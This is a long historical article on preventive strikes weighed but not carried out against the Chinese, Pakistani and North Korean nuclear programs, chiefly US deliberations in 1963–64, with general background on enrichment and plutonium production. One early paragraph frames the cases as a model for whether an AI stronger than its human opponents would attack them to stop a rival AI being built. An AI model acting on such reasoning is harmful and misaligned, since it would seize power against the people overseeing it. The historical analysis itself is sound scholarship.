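# Preventive strikes considered and rejected against the Chinese, Pakistani and North Korean nuclear programs

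## What a preventive strike on a nuclear program can and cannot destroy

A preventive strike on a nuclear program is an attack on plants that another state could one day use to make nuclear weapons, made when that state is not about to attack anyone. Governments have often considered such strikes but seldom carried them out. Harvard's Belfer Center found arguably three targeted attacks on nuclear infrastructure: Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway in 1942–43, Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and its bombing of a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007. Israel and the United States have since bombed Iranian nuclear sites, in June 2025 and again in 2026.

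Foreign governments considered bombing the nuclear programs of China, Pakistan and North Korea but did not, and all three countries went on to build nuclear arsenals. The United States weighed an attack on China's nuclear sites in 1963 and 1964. In 1979 the press reported that the United States was weighing action against Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant, then under construction at Kahuta, and during the 1980s similar reports described Indian and Israeli plans for a raid there. In 1994 the United States considered destroying North Korea's nuclear complex at Yongbyon.

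| Program | Sites at issue | Years of the strike debate | First nuclear test |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Several, including the Lanzhou enrichment plant | 1963–64 | October 1964 |
| Pakistan | Kahuta enrichment plant | 1979 (United States); 1980s (India and Israel) | May 1998 |
| North Korea | Yongbyon reactor and reprocessing complex | 1994 | October 2006 |

A nuclear test shows that a state has a bomb, but the state may have had one earlier. A competent designer can be confident that a simple fission weapon will work without a nuclear test, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), a study for the US Congress.

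The three decisions are also relevant to AI safety, where one question is whether an AI system more powerful than its human opponents would attack them to stop them from building a rival. In each case, a stronger country had a similar motive but did not attack.

### Prevention and pre-emption

Strategists use "pre-emptive" more narrowly than officials and journalists, who often apply it to any first strike. In *The Implications of Preemptive and Preventive War Doctrines*, Gray (2007) defines pre-emption as striking first against an attack that is already under way or very credibly imminent. The enemy has already decided on war, and the only choice left is whether to hit first or absorb the blow. A preventive war is "a war of discretion", in which the attacker chooses to fight now because it fears what the other side may be able to do later. Gray, who thinks the United States should keep the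 preventive option for rare use, also calls it "shooting on suspicion".

An attacker has to guess more about the size and timing of a distant threat than of a near one. Nuclear programs make this worse because a target with a few bombs can retaliate with them, so an attacker who wants to avoid that must strike early, when the evidence is thin. Actual strikes fit this pattern. The Belfer Center notes that states have attacked enemies they suspected of developing a weapons option and have left alone adversaries on the threshold of a bomb.

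Even specialists sometimes use "preventive" and "pre-emptive" interchangeably. Burr and Richelson (2001) describe a State Department memorandum of September 1964 as an assessment of the drawbacks of a "pre-emptive strike" on China's facilities, although no Chinese attack was expected (*The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*, a collection of declassified documents). Under Gray's definition, that strike and the others in the table would have been preventive.

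The difference between pre-emption and prevention matters most when the attacker has to justify itself, because a government acting preventively can cite only a forecast rather than the enemy's preparations. Gray considers preventive action "legal, or legal enough" under the right of self-defense in the United Nations Charter, but concedes that this reading is open to criticism because it in effect leaves states with no legal constraint on going to war.

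### Two routes to fissile material

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, meaning plutonium or highly enriched uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. Producing it is the hardest stage of making a bomb and, short of a test explosion, the most visible. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb.

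Both routes begin with uranium ore, which a mill processes into a concentrate called yellowcake. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain one.

On the uranium route, a chemical plant turns yellowcake into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas when warmed. An enrichment plant then raises the share of uranium-235, using the fact that molecules containing it are less than 1 percent lighter than the others. China's plant at Lanzhou used gaseous diffusion, in which compressors push the gas through porous barriers and the lighter molecules get through a little faster. Each barrier enriches the gas very little, so a diffusion plant needs a very long chain of them, housed in enormous buildings and using a great deal of electricity.

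A gas centrifuge, the machine Pakistan installed at Kahuta, enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. The heavier molecules move toward the wall, and pipes draw off a slightly enriched stream from nearer the middle. A single centrifuge produces very little, so engineers link thousands of them in groups called cascades. Most power reactors run on uranium with 2 to 5 percent uranium-235. Anything above 20 percent counts as highly enriched, and weapons-grade material is about 90 percent. Producing 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, which contains 22.5 kilograms of uranium-235, takes at least 3.2 tonnes of natural uranium, and in practice more, because no plant extracts all the uranium-235.

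The plutonium route can skip enrichment altogether. If graphite or heavy water slows the neutrons inside a reactor, natural uranium is good enough as fuel. While the reactor runs, neutrons convert some of the uranium-238 into plutonium-239. The Office of Technology Assessment gives a rule of thumb: about 1 gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat. A 30-megawatt reactor that runs 90 percent of the time therefore yields

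30 × 0.9 × 365 ≈ 9,900 grams a year,

or a little more than one significant quantity. Operators who want weapons take the fuel out early, because long exposure builds up other plutonium isotopes that make a bomb harder to design. The plutonium is then locked inside intensely radioactive used fuel. Reprocessing gets it out: working by remote control behind thick shielding, technicians chop up the fuel, dissolve it in acid and separate the plutonium chemically.

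Whether a state produces plutonium or enriched uranium, metalworkers must turn it into metal and shape it into a core. The other parts of the bomb, such as the explosives, detonators and electronics, are much cheaper to develop than the core material, and a state can work on them for years before it has any of that material. This work is also much harder for outsiders to detect. An attacker therefore targets the plants that make fissile material, which the Office of Technology Assessment calls the principal "chokepoints".

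### Reactors, centrifuge halls and what an attacker must find

A reactor is the easiest of these plants to bomb because it stays in one place and gives off heat, and a state that bought it abroad cannot easily get another. Albright, Brannan and Shire (2008), in *Can military strikes destroy Iran's gas centrifuge program?*, point out that Israel used fewer than ten aircraft in each of its raids on the Iraqi and Syrian reactors, and that neither country could make the main components itself. A diffusion plant is also vulnerable because it is huge and cannot be moved.

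Reprocessing needs shielding, and a large plant is easy to recognize, but the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an American research group, warned in 2004 that small covert plants had become much easier to build than experts had believed 25 years earlier. Bombing a reactor stops it from making more plutonium but does not destroy fuel that the operators have already removed and taken elsewhere. Once they have separated the plutonium, it is easy to move, because the amount needed for a bomb weighs less than a suitcase.

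Centrifuges are the worst case for an attacker. They need far less power and floor space than diffusion, and NPEC noted that a state can spread them over several hidden sites, which diffusion does not permit. A country that runs thousands of centrifuges has had to learn to manufacture them, so if an attacker destroys the enrichment hall but misses the workshops, the country can build replacements.

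Albright and colleagues traced the workshops that made centrifuge parts for Iran's program as it stood until 2003. A father and son assembled about ten centrifuge motors a day in what was little more than a garage in Tehran. A former car-parts firm with about ten employees made the outer casings. Iran had bought 67 tonnes of special steel in Britain, enough for a key rotor part in some 33,000 centrifuges, and the location of the precision equipment that shaped it was unknown. Iran kept its uranium hexafluoride in many small, thick-walled canisters, which bombs would have to hit almost directly to destroy.

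The attacker therefore needs good intelligence, but how good is disputed. Gray argues that it need only be "good enough", since requiring perfect knowledge would rule out every preventive strike. That is a reasonable standard for a reactor, but even "good enough" can be out of reach for a centrifuge program, because the attacker may not know that the program exists. An attacker may also watch the wrong buildings because it expects the wrong route to a bomb. American analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but it used uranium. In the 1970s they made the same assumption about Pakistan, as the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010) recounts, and were late to notice that Pakistan was buying parts for centrifuges.

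Albright and colleagues concluded in 2008 that bombing was unlikely to greatly reduce Iran's ability to rebuild its centrifuge program. The strikes of 2025 and 2026 have partially tested that forecast, with mixed results so far. The 12-day campaign of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged all but one of Iran's known enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026) reported that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council in October 2026 that his agency had seen no attempt to repair any of the damaged sites since the June 2025 campaign. The 2008 study would have led readers to expect visible repairs within those sixteen months.

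The exception is a plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the bombing began. Inspectors have never been inside, and the IAEA does not know exactly where it is or whether it holds nuclear material. The agency also has not been able to verify what happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Satellites can show that nobody is clearing rubble at a bombed site, but they are much less useful for finding a garage that makes motors.

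### Delay is not the end of a program

Delaying a nuclear program means adding to the time the target state needs to build a bomb, while ending it means that the state gives up the attempt or permanently loses the means to make one. Strikes can wreck plants and, with luck, bury or scatter stocks of material, but most of the engineers who ran the plants survive and keep their knowledge. Grossi made this point about Iran in a March 2026 interview (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026). He accepted that the strikes had "rolled back the program considerably", but described centrifuge work as bending, welding and spinning metal, and added that "you cannot unlearn what you've learned". In his view, no war short of a nuclear one could destroy such a capability.

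A government's wish for a bomb can survive a strike too, and may even grow stronger. The standard example is Iraq after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005) quotes the Duelfer Report, the findings of the American-led team that searched Iraq for weapons after the 2003 invasion, which said that the loss of the reactor and the failure to replace it "compelled the Iraqis to pursue a more clandestine uranium enrichment program". A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2005) argues that Saddam Hussein's nuclear ambitions grew from a side project into an obsession, and that by 1991 Iraq was closer to a uranium bomb than Osirak might ever have brought it to a plutonium one. Dan Reiter, a political scientist at Emory University, concluded that the raid did not substantially delay the Iraqi program and may have hastened it.

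Albright and colleagues nevertheless credit the Osirak raid with setting Iraq back several years. The raid did delay an Iraqi *plutonium* bomb by years, but Reiter is concerned with the program as a whole, including the uranium route that Iraq took up afterward. The effect on the whole program is what matters to an attacker, but it is harder to establish because nobody can observe how fast Iraq would have moved if Osirak had been left standing.

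Coalition aircraft bombed Iraq for 43 days in 1991 but failed to destroy its nuclear program, much of which the coalition had not found. UN inspectors then ended the program by going from site to site and breaking up the equipment on the ground. Iraq gave them access only because it had lost the war.

Delay can still be worthwhile. Albright and colleagues write that people often judge a strike a success if it delays a program by at least "several years", and American analysts in 1964 expected an attack on China to gain four to five years. In that time a government may fall or a treaty may come into force. Hiding a program is also expensive. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a full-scale program without foreign help, especially a secret one, can cost 10 to 50 times as much as a small program run mostly in the open or with outside help. Gray accepts a partial result for such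 reasons, as long as the expected benefits far outweigh the harm. That harm includes retaliation, which may fall on a nearby ally or city instead of the attacker's own territory, and the loss of allies and standing from an unprovoked strike.

American officials understood the limits of a strike before China's first nuclear test. In a June 1964 memorandum that Burr and Richelson describe, Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, summarized his study of possible attacks on China's nuclear facilities. He wrote that the United States could not be sure of eliminating China's capability and that China could rebuild in any case.

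## Kennedy looks for a way to stop China's bomb, 1963

Robert Johnson wrote that memorandum near the end of a search for options that had begun under President John F. Kennedy in January 1963. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, trace China's bomb program to January 1955, when Mao Zedong authorized it during a confrontation with the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait. Mao told his Politburo the next year, "If we don't want to be bullied, we have to have this thing" (quoted in Burr 2014, *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*). Soviet experts helped at first. The aid agreement began to break down in June 1959, before the Soviet Union had delivered a promised sample bomb or any of the key equipment for a plutonium plant, and the Chinese continued alone.

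State Department officials worried less about a Chinese nuclear attack than about how China's neighbors would react to a Chinese bomb. Those countries might loosen their ties with the United States, or some, such as India, might build bombs of their own. Kennedy was more alarmed. One of his advisers recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese test was likely to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s".

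On January 10, 1963, McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, told CIA director John McCone that Cuba and the Chinese nuclear program were foremost in the president's mind. Bundy said Kennedy believed that a nuclear China "would so upset the world political scene [that] it would ...", and that the United States should be "prepared to take some form of action" unless the Chinese gave up the effort. "Some form of action" could have meant anything from diplomacy to bombing. McCone admitted that the CIA knew very little for certain about how far China had got.

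Kennedy was then negotiating a nuclear test ban treaty with the Soviet Union. He told the National Security Council on January 22 that the main purpose of the talks was to "halt or delay" a Chinese bomb. China was not going to sign, so the treaty could only do this if the two superpowers used it to put pressure on the Chinese. The next day W. Averell Harriman, a veteran diplomat, wrote to Kennedy proposing an understanding with the Soviets that would cover both China and Germany, since Soviet leaders dreaded a nuclear-armed Germany. He suggested that the two powers could then compel China to stop, "threatening to take out the facilities if necessary".

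### What the Joint Chiefs advised in April

In February Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff how "persuasion, pressure, or coercion" might get China to sign a test ban. This question was narrower than Kennedy's, because signing would have committed China not to test but left the plants at Lanzhou and elsewhere running.

The Chiefs replied on April 29 with a long list of options. The milder ones were diplomatic and propaganda campaigns and inducements such as trade, food aid and membership in international organizations. The harsher ones included sabotage or invasion by the Chinese Nationalists, who had lost the civil war to Mao in 1949 and now governed Taiwan. The Chiefs also listed a naval blockade, a South Korean invasion of North Korea to put pressure on China's border, and conventional air attacks on the nuclear plants. The last resort was to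 drop a tactical nuclear weapon on a selected Chinese target.

General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, signed the cover memo as acting chairman. The Joint Chiefs' official history calls him a driving force behind the firebombing of Japanese cities in 1945 and records that civilian officials found him too bellicose in a crisis. He still concluded that it was "unrealistic to use overt military force". China might not keep a treaty it had been forced to sign. If the United States acted alone, it had to expect retaliation and escalation, and it would struggle to justify itself abroad. The Chiefs thought that China might hit back at American allies in Asia, and that stopping such an attack would probably take tactical nuclear weapons.

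Soviet consent would have changed that calculation. China was still formally a Soviet ally, and the Chiefs expected the Soviet Union to intervene if the Americans went too far. If China had faced both superpowers, it would have had no protector and much less reason to fight back. LeMay wrote that if the United States bombed the nuclear plants, Soviet cooperation could "well be the difference between escalation and quick acquiescence". The Chiefs doubted that Soviet leaders would be interested. Burr and Richelson point out in their notes on the report that the Chiefs also overrated what Soviet leaders could achieve, because they had not grasped how deep the quarrel between China and the Soviet Union had become.

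### Approaches to the Soviet Union

Civilian officials were more hopeful. On May 17 McGeorge Bundy had lunch with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, and proposed a "private and serious exchange of views" on the Chinese program. Dobrynin turned the conversation to the multilateral force, an American plan for a NATO-controlled fleet armed with nuclear missiles that would give West Germany a say in their use. He said this plan did not make it easier for his government to deal with China's nuclear ambitions. Bundy replied that the force would serve Soviet interests by tying West Germany more closely to NATO, but Dobrynin would not discuss China.

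Arthur Barber, one of Nitze's assistants, concluded that the United States would have to give up or substantially change the multilateral force to get Soviet help. In June, after Kennedy announced that he would send an envoy to Moscow for test ban talks, Barber prepared a paper called "Aborting the CHICOM Nuclear Capability" ("CHICOM" was official shorthand for "Chinese Communist"). He laid out a series of escalating joint steps, from political persuasion led by the Soviet Union to a joint bombing of a "minimum complex" of Chinese installations by American and Soviet aircraft.

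At a meeting on June 21, Kennedy asked how his envoy should handle China in Moscow. William Foster, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, answered that the United States and the Soviet Union together could deal with the Chinese "even if it required an accidental drop on their facilities". Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, recorded the remark in his diary. Foster presumably meant a bombing that the attacker would pass off as a mistake. Burr observes that it is hard to see how anyone could have staged such an accident deep in the Chinese interior.

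Kennedy was willing to consider the concession Barber had described. At a cabinet meeting a few weeks before the mission, he raised the possibility of "giving up the MLF concept" (the multilateral force) as part of an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. McGeorge Bundy saw the force as a bargaining point. Secretary of State Dean Rusk objected that America's allies were too deeply involved in it, and Kennedy let the matter drop.

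Harriman, Kennedy's envoy, reached Moscow on July 14. Kennedy cabled him that even a small Chinese nuclear force "could be very dangerous to us all" and told him to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet premier, was willing "either to take Soviet action or to accept U.S. action" to limit or prevent China's nuclear development.

Khrushchev was unwilling to do either. He said he could not agree to isolate China while France was also refusing to join the test ban. He played down the quarrel with Beijing and denied that Chinese bombs would threaten the Soviet Union. In his view they would make China "more restrained", because "whenever someone lacked [nuclear] means he was the one who shouted the loudest".

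Khrushchev had other reasons that he could hardly give to an American. A Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping had just broken off bitter ideological talks in Moscow, and the breach dismayed some Soviet leaders. Burr and Richelson argue that Khrushchev could not risk discussing action against a fellow communist state, since even a rumor of such a discussion would have damaged Soviet standing in the communist movement. Giving up the multilateral force would not have removed that difficulty, so Barber's bargain might well have failed even if Rusk had accepted it.

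Although Khrushchev had refused, the Soviet leadership was "clearly against" a Chinese bomb, according to Thomas Hughes, the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau (Hughes (1963), in *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition Of A Nuclear-Weapons Capability*). In 1969 the Soviet Union threatened to attack China's nuclear sites, but in 1963 Soviet officials would go no further than a treaty. Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, told Kennedy in October that an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons would make China's political situation "more difficult and delicate". Bundy raised the issue with Dobrynin again in September 1964 but made no more progress than at their earlier lunch.

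Harriman came home with the Limited Test Ban Treaty but without the Soviet consent on which LeMay had said so much would depend. American officials kept planning anyway. On July 31, four days after the embassy in Moscow reported Khrushchev's answer, William Bundy, a senior Pentagon official and McGeorge's brother, asked the Joint Chiefs for a plan to attack China's nuclear plants with conventional weapons. He wanted the "severest impact and delay". The next day Kennedy told reporters that China presented a "menacing situation" and that he would like to take steps to make it less likely to become a full nuclear power.

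### Commandos from Taiwan

Another possible partner, Taiwan's security chief Chiang Ching-kuo, arrived in September. His father, President Chiang Kai-shek, still hoped to reconquer the mainland, and a Chinese bomb would probably end that hope. McCone had invited the younger Chiang, although the public story was that the State Department had.

Chiang met McGeorge Bundy on September 10. According to the Office of the Historian's *Draft Minutes*, he said his government had located missile sites and atomic installations on the mainland and wanted to work with the United States to remove them. His government would take full political responsibility and needed only transport and technical assistance. He also described a wider campaign of coastal raids and parachute drops, which would grow from small teams to large ones in three stages, six months apart.

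The offer dealt with one of LeMay's objections, because the United States could attribute the attack to someone else and would not have to defend it. Bundy was interested, and said that his government gave high priority to weakening the Chinese regime, "particularly its nuclear growth". But he worried about bringing the two communist powers back together. He expected their split to widen unless some extreme force reversed it, such as a major attack on the mainland in which the United States played the dominant part. He told Chiang that such an attack still risked Soviet intervention and might always do so.

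Bundy also pointed out that Taiwan's small raids over the previous two or three years had achieved little, and questioned whether bigger ones would do better. He said any decision to act should depend on sound intelligence about Chinese strength, on the operation's political usefulness, and on what would happen to both governments if it failed.

The next day, Kennedy asked Chiang whether aircraft could really carry 300 to 500 men to a place as distant as Baotou, in northern China, and whether the Chinese were likely to shoot the planes down. Chiang answered that CIA officials had told him the day before that such a raid was feasible. This is unlikely to have reassured Kennedy, because in April 1961 the CIA had landed a force of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro, and Castro's army had defeated them within three days. Kennedy told Chiang that he did not want another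 operation "based more on hope than on realistic appraisals", and that the two governments first needed better intelligence about conditions on the mainland.

In March 1963 a U-2 spy plane, flown by a pilot from Taiwan, photographed the complex at Baotou. American analysts decided that it contained a small reactor for making plutonium, apparently because it looked like a French one. Baotou actually processed uranium, some of it for enrichment. The material for China's first bomb was to come from Lanzhou, which the analysts had discounted because they estimated that the diffusion plant there had room for only about 1,800 compressor stages, and weapons-grade uranium required some 4,000. Lanzhou was only months away from producing enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb. Chiang Kai-shek's intelligence services believed that the plant was already running, but nobody in Washington seems to have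 taken their report seriously. Commandos who wrecked Baotou might have interrupted China's supply of processed uranium, but they would have left the enrichment plant standing.

The visit ended in a compromise in which McCone and Chiang agreed to set up a joint planning group to study whether teams from Taiwan could attack the nuclear sites. The highest authorities on both sides would have to approve any operation. The CIA's *Notes for Mr. McCone* (1963), dated October 1, recorded that Chiang had gone home understanding that the United States would not support any abrupt attempt to retake the mainland by force.

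### The air plan

An air attack looked simple to some outsiders. Stewart Alsop, a columnist with access to Kennedy and his advisers, wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that the president's inner circle had agreed in principle to keep China from becoming a nuclear power "by whatever means". He called destroying China's plants a "technically easy problem" that would take a "few rather small bangs".

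On November 4 General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, considered a draft air plan and found it unsatisfactory. Two weeks later he sent his colleagues a paper on covert and paramilitary ways to "prevent or delay" China's success, for discussion under the heading "Unconventional Warfare Program BRAVO". He complained that nobody had yet written on the subject, although the Chiefs' April report had covered sabotage and air strikes.

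That autumn the United States also had a pilot from Taiwan try to fly a U-2 with an infrared camera over Baotou, but the flight failed. The planners wanted to know whether the supposed reactor there was hot, because they considered a running reactor off limits for an attack due to its radioactive contents.

Planning continued after Kennedy's assassination on November 22. In mid-December the Joint Chiefs completed the plan that William Bundy had requested in July. The attack would do severe damage but require a large number of sorties, or individual aircraft flights. In *Destruction of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (1964), George Rathjens, an arms control official, summarized a State Department study and wrote that a non-nuclear attack would have to be "relatively heavy" to destroy the plants.

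An operation of that size could not pass for an accident, and the Chinese could easily mistake it for the start of a general war. The number of sorties probably also explains why the Chiefs proposed looking into a nuclear attack on the same sites. Burr and Richelson are sure that nobody took up the suggestion.

The covert options were at an earlier stage. On December 13, William Bundy told his superior, Roswell Gilpatric, in *JCS Proposal Concerning Communist China* (1963) that Taylor's paper lacked the detail to show which of its steps, "if any", might be feasible. Bundy wrote that intelligence officers, scientists and operational planners would have to work that out together, but that it seemed "worth a try". Gilpatric sent the paper to McCone the same day with a short note, also titled *JCS Proposal Concerning Communist China* (1963), asking for his first reaction before it went to the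 committee that supervised covert operations.

### What Kennedy intended

Historians disagree about how close Kennedy came to using force. In 1988 Gordon Chang published the first documentary account of the discussions and portrayed a president ready for drastic measures. In a book published the same year, McGeorge Bundy replied that there had been only "talk, not serious planning or real intent". The historian Lawrence Freedman also doubts that Kennedy was pressing for a strike, and argues that he had no specific action in mind when he cabled Harriman in July. Burr and Richelson side with Chang and write that Kennedy and his advisers "did much more than talk".

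Bundy knew as much about the matter as anyone alive, but he was not a neutral witness, because he had carried Kennedy's message to McCone, sounded out Dobrynin and encouraged Chiang Ching-kuo to work on a plan.

The documents contradict him on planning. The Pentagon asked for an air plan and the Joint Chiefs produced one, while the CIA agreed to study commando raids with a foreign government. But this planning was preliminary. Taylor was unhappy with the air plan a few weeks before it was due, and by December William Bundy could not tell whether any of the covert schemes would work. No civilian official had yet made a detailed study of what an attack would achieve. Robert Johnson, who was already arguing that a Chinese bomb would change little, did not finish such a study until April 1964.

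Kennedy's intent is harder to establish. The most vivid evidence is Foster's recollection, in an August 1964 interview, that the president would "think out loud" about sending "an anonymous airplane" to take out the Chinese facilities, of which there were only a couple. This doesn't show that Kennedy had decided to strike, and Foster was speaking more than eight months after Kennedy's death.

The July cable to Harriman is better evidence, because it dates from the time and came from Kennedy himself. The word "action" is vague, as Freedman says, but Kennedy wanted to know whether Khrushchev would *accept* American action, and he did not need Soviet permission for a diplomatic protest or a propaganda campaign. He had also heard Foster talk of bombing less than four weeks earlier. He probably wanted to keep force available and hoped the Soviet Union would agree to it. His conversation with Chiang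 in September is evidence against this reading, because he responded mainly with doubts to a concrete proposal for an attack. No released document shows him ordering a strike, or deciding to order one if the Soviet Union refused to help.

Several records that might resolve the question are missing, classified or vague. If McCone began any planning after his January meeting with Bundy, it remains classified. The minutes of Kennedy's talks with the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, in late June mention "methods" of preventing the spread of nuclear weapons without describing them. Burr and Richelson could find no details of what the joint planning group with Taiwan did, and Taylor's November study may not survive in the Joint Chiefs' files. The air plans had not surfaced by 2014 either.

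Even Foster's phrase "accidental drop" was secret for decades. State Department editors cut it from Seaborg's diary entry when they printed the entry in the department's official documentary series. Unredacted, the National Security Archive's blog, has described how the phrase came out only after the Department of Energy agreed to review the passage again. The meeting was also taped. Burr reported in 2014 that the Kennedy Library held a rough transcript, still classified, and that it was unclear whether the tape still existed.

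## The 1964 study and Johnson's decision to let China test

While the Pentagon and the CIA looked for ways to stop China's bomb, Robert Johnson, the East Asia specialist on the State Department's Policy Planning Council, was assessing how much harm it would do. He finished a draft of more than 200 pages in June 1963 and circulated a version half as long, *A Chinese Communist Nuclear Detonation and Nuclear Capability* (1963), on October 15. Officials from the Pentagon, the CIA and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had worked on it with him and broadly agreed with it.

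### Why Robert Johnson expected caution

Johnson thought the most important fact about the military situation was its "great asymmetry". American nuclear forces could already reach China, but China would not be able to reach the United States for many years. A small Chinese force could do serious damage to American bases in Asia, but the United States could reply by destroying China as a modern state. China therefore had little reason to use nuclear weapons first unless its own territory was under serious attack. A few bombs might even make its leaders more careful. Their first bombers and missiles would be easy to destroy, and they would have to assume that the United States might attack them early in any major war.

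Johnson checked this reasoning against hypothetical wars, using a study by the RAND Corporation, a research organization that worked for the Air Force. Even if China had a hundred weapons and struck first, American forces in the Pacific could destroy enough of China's remaining weapons to end the serious threat to the American position there.

Johnson thought a Chinese bomb would constrain the United States less than some people argued. They argued that the United States could no longer threaten to use nuclear weapons in Asia without risking a nuclear reply. But that threat was already weak because using nuclear weapons would be so politically damaging, and it was largely irrelevant to the guerrilla wars that communist movements in the region were choosing to fight.

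Like others at the State Department, he worried more about the bomb's political effects. He expected China to use it to weaken its neighbors' will to resist and to test American resolve with limited military moves. China might make such a move against the small islands that Taiwan held just off the Chinese coast, because the American commitment to defend them was ambiguous and many European allies did not support it. He recommended reassuring friendly governments, keeping strong conventional forces within reach, and reacting to the first Chinese test quietly enough that nobody would overestimate its importance.

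Senior officials liked the paper. At a planning meeting with Rusk, they agreed that a Chinese bomb would heighten existing issues rather than create wholly new ones, according to the State Department's *Highlights From Secretary of State Rusk's Policy Planning Meeting*. Robert Komer of the National Security Council staff wrote to McGeorge Bundy that if China was going to stay cautious, "there would be less incentive for us" to attack its plants. Burr and Richelson think Kennedy probably never saw the paper.

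The Institute for Defense Analyses, which had studied the question for the Pentagon in 1962, saw a greater risk than Johnson did that China would escalate a conflict to nuclear war. Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a Soviet specialist at the State Department, was even less worried than Johnson. In a paper that Burr published in 2014, he argued that a modest Chinese force might serve American interests if it could threaten the Soviet Union but not the United States.

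### The search for a justification

Walt Rostow, the head of the Policy Planning Council, then had Johnson study the attack itself. Johnson completed the top-secret *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action Against the Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities* (1964) on April 14. Rostow sent it to Bundy the following week, telling him it reflected the broad consensus of the officials who had discussed it, including some from the Pentagon and the CIA.

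Johnson began by ruling out an attack that was "simply a power play", even one made jointly with the Soviet Union, because it would do too much political damage. An open attack would need a justification that other governments might accept, and he looked for one in Chinese aggression and in arms control.

If China launched a major attack on South Korea, India or Taiwan, the United States could threaten to bomb the nuclear plants, or bomb them along with other targets. This was the best justification available, but Johnson pointed out that China was very unlikely to launch such an attack. Its support for guerrillas in Southeast Asia would not be enough to justify a strike. The United States also could not easily pass off the bombing as a side effect of border fighting, since the plants were deep in the interior. An advance warning would only prompt China to put air defenses around them.

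The arms control route was even less promising. The United States would have to establish by treaty that no further country had a right to nuclear weapons, and then enforce the treaty against a China that had not signed it. France was unlikely to join, the Soviet Union would probably not join without France, and China would probably test before negotiations finished. Once it had tested, other governments would regard China as an existing nuclear power, like France.

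Covert action seemed the easiest option politically, but Johnson found only one version worth considering. The United States had no agents in China who could do the job. Taiwan had no real bomber force, so a bombing raid in its name would have clearly implicated Washington. That left the parachute drop that Chiang Ching-kuo had discussed with the CIA. Johnson thought a hundred men might overwhelm the guards at one plant and damage key equipment before Chinese forces destroyed the team. He noted that Taiwan's landing teams usually went on missions with almost no chance of survival.

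A team could not demolish a whole plant, however. Several teams would also have to strike different plants at the same time, because the first raid would alert the guards at the others. China might also keep quiet about a successful raid and make superficial repairs, so that American analysts could not tell from photographs whether a reactor still worked.

### What an attack would gain and cost

Johnson estimated that an attack would "at best" put the plants out of operation for perhaps four to five years. He gave no calculation for this figure.

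He knew of two targets, the supposed plutonium reactor at Baotou and the diffusion plant at Lanzhou, which he believed was incomplete. Two other areas might well contain plutonium plants. Analysts expected to finish studying photographs of the whole country within a year, but some of the photographs would be out of date and a small reactor was hard to recognize. The United States might therefore attack and miss something, and China might then show the world that it was still making bombs. Johnson asked how people would react to such a "half-finished" effort.

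Even if a strike succeeded completely, the United States would have to consider attacking again "under less favorable circumstances" once China had rebuilt. By then China might have some bombs, and the attackers would have to destroy airfields and missile sites as well as factories. Johnson recognized that this was a reason to act early, but he doubted that an acceptable justification would appear soon, "if ever". The years gained would be useful only if the United States used them to change the situation in some basic way, and he could suggest little beyond strengthening the non-communist forces in Asia.

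For a more permanent effect, Johnson wrote, the United States would have to destroy China's research facilities and probably also kill its "relevant research and engineering personnel". He thought this hardly possible, because a laboratory can look like any other building, so photographs could not identify it. It would also be even harder to justify than bombing a factory, and he did not pursue the idea.

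He did not expect China to answer a conventional raid with nuclear weapons, even if it had a few, because it would want to keep them to deter further attacks. It might instead bomb a comparable target, such as an Indian reactor, or attack Taiwan. The United States would then have had to choose between counterattacking, which would do it further political harm, and leaving an ally to suffer for an American decision. Soviet forces were very unlikely to intervene if the Americans bombed only the nuclear plants, but Soviet leaders were just as unlikely to promise beforehand that they would stay out.

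Robert Johnson expected other countries to see an attack as "provocative and dangerous" unless it followed major Chinese aggression. China would present it as a racist attempt to keep nonwhite countries militarily inferior. An attack would also contradict American officials, who were telling Asian governments, on his advice, that a Chinese bomb would matter little.

He concluded that the bomb was not significant enough to justify "great political costs or high military risks". That conclusion depended on his claim, in a paper of the previous October, that the bomb would change little. A president who found a Chinese bomb intolerable, as Bundy said Kennedy did, might have thought a delay of four or five years worth a crisis over Taiwan. Johnson's critics therefore concentrated on his claim about the bomb's effects.

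### Bundy and Rathjens disagree

McGeorge Bundy, who had stayed on under President Lyndon Johnson, was one of them. On April 20 he and a colleague complained that a summary of Robert Johnson's thinking "defused the issue too much", and argued that a Chinese bomb would have far greater political consequences than it suggested. He had also written "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered '64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*. Burr and Richelson think it is unclear whether he supported an attack or only more work on the idea. Rusk leaned against a strike, and at the end of April he sent the president a short summary that called preventive military action "undesirable", except possibly as part of a wider response to major Chinese aggression.

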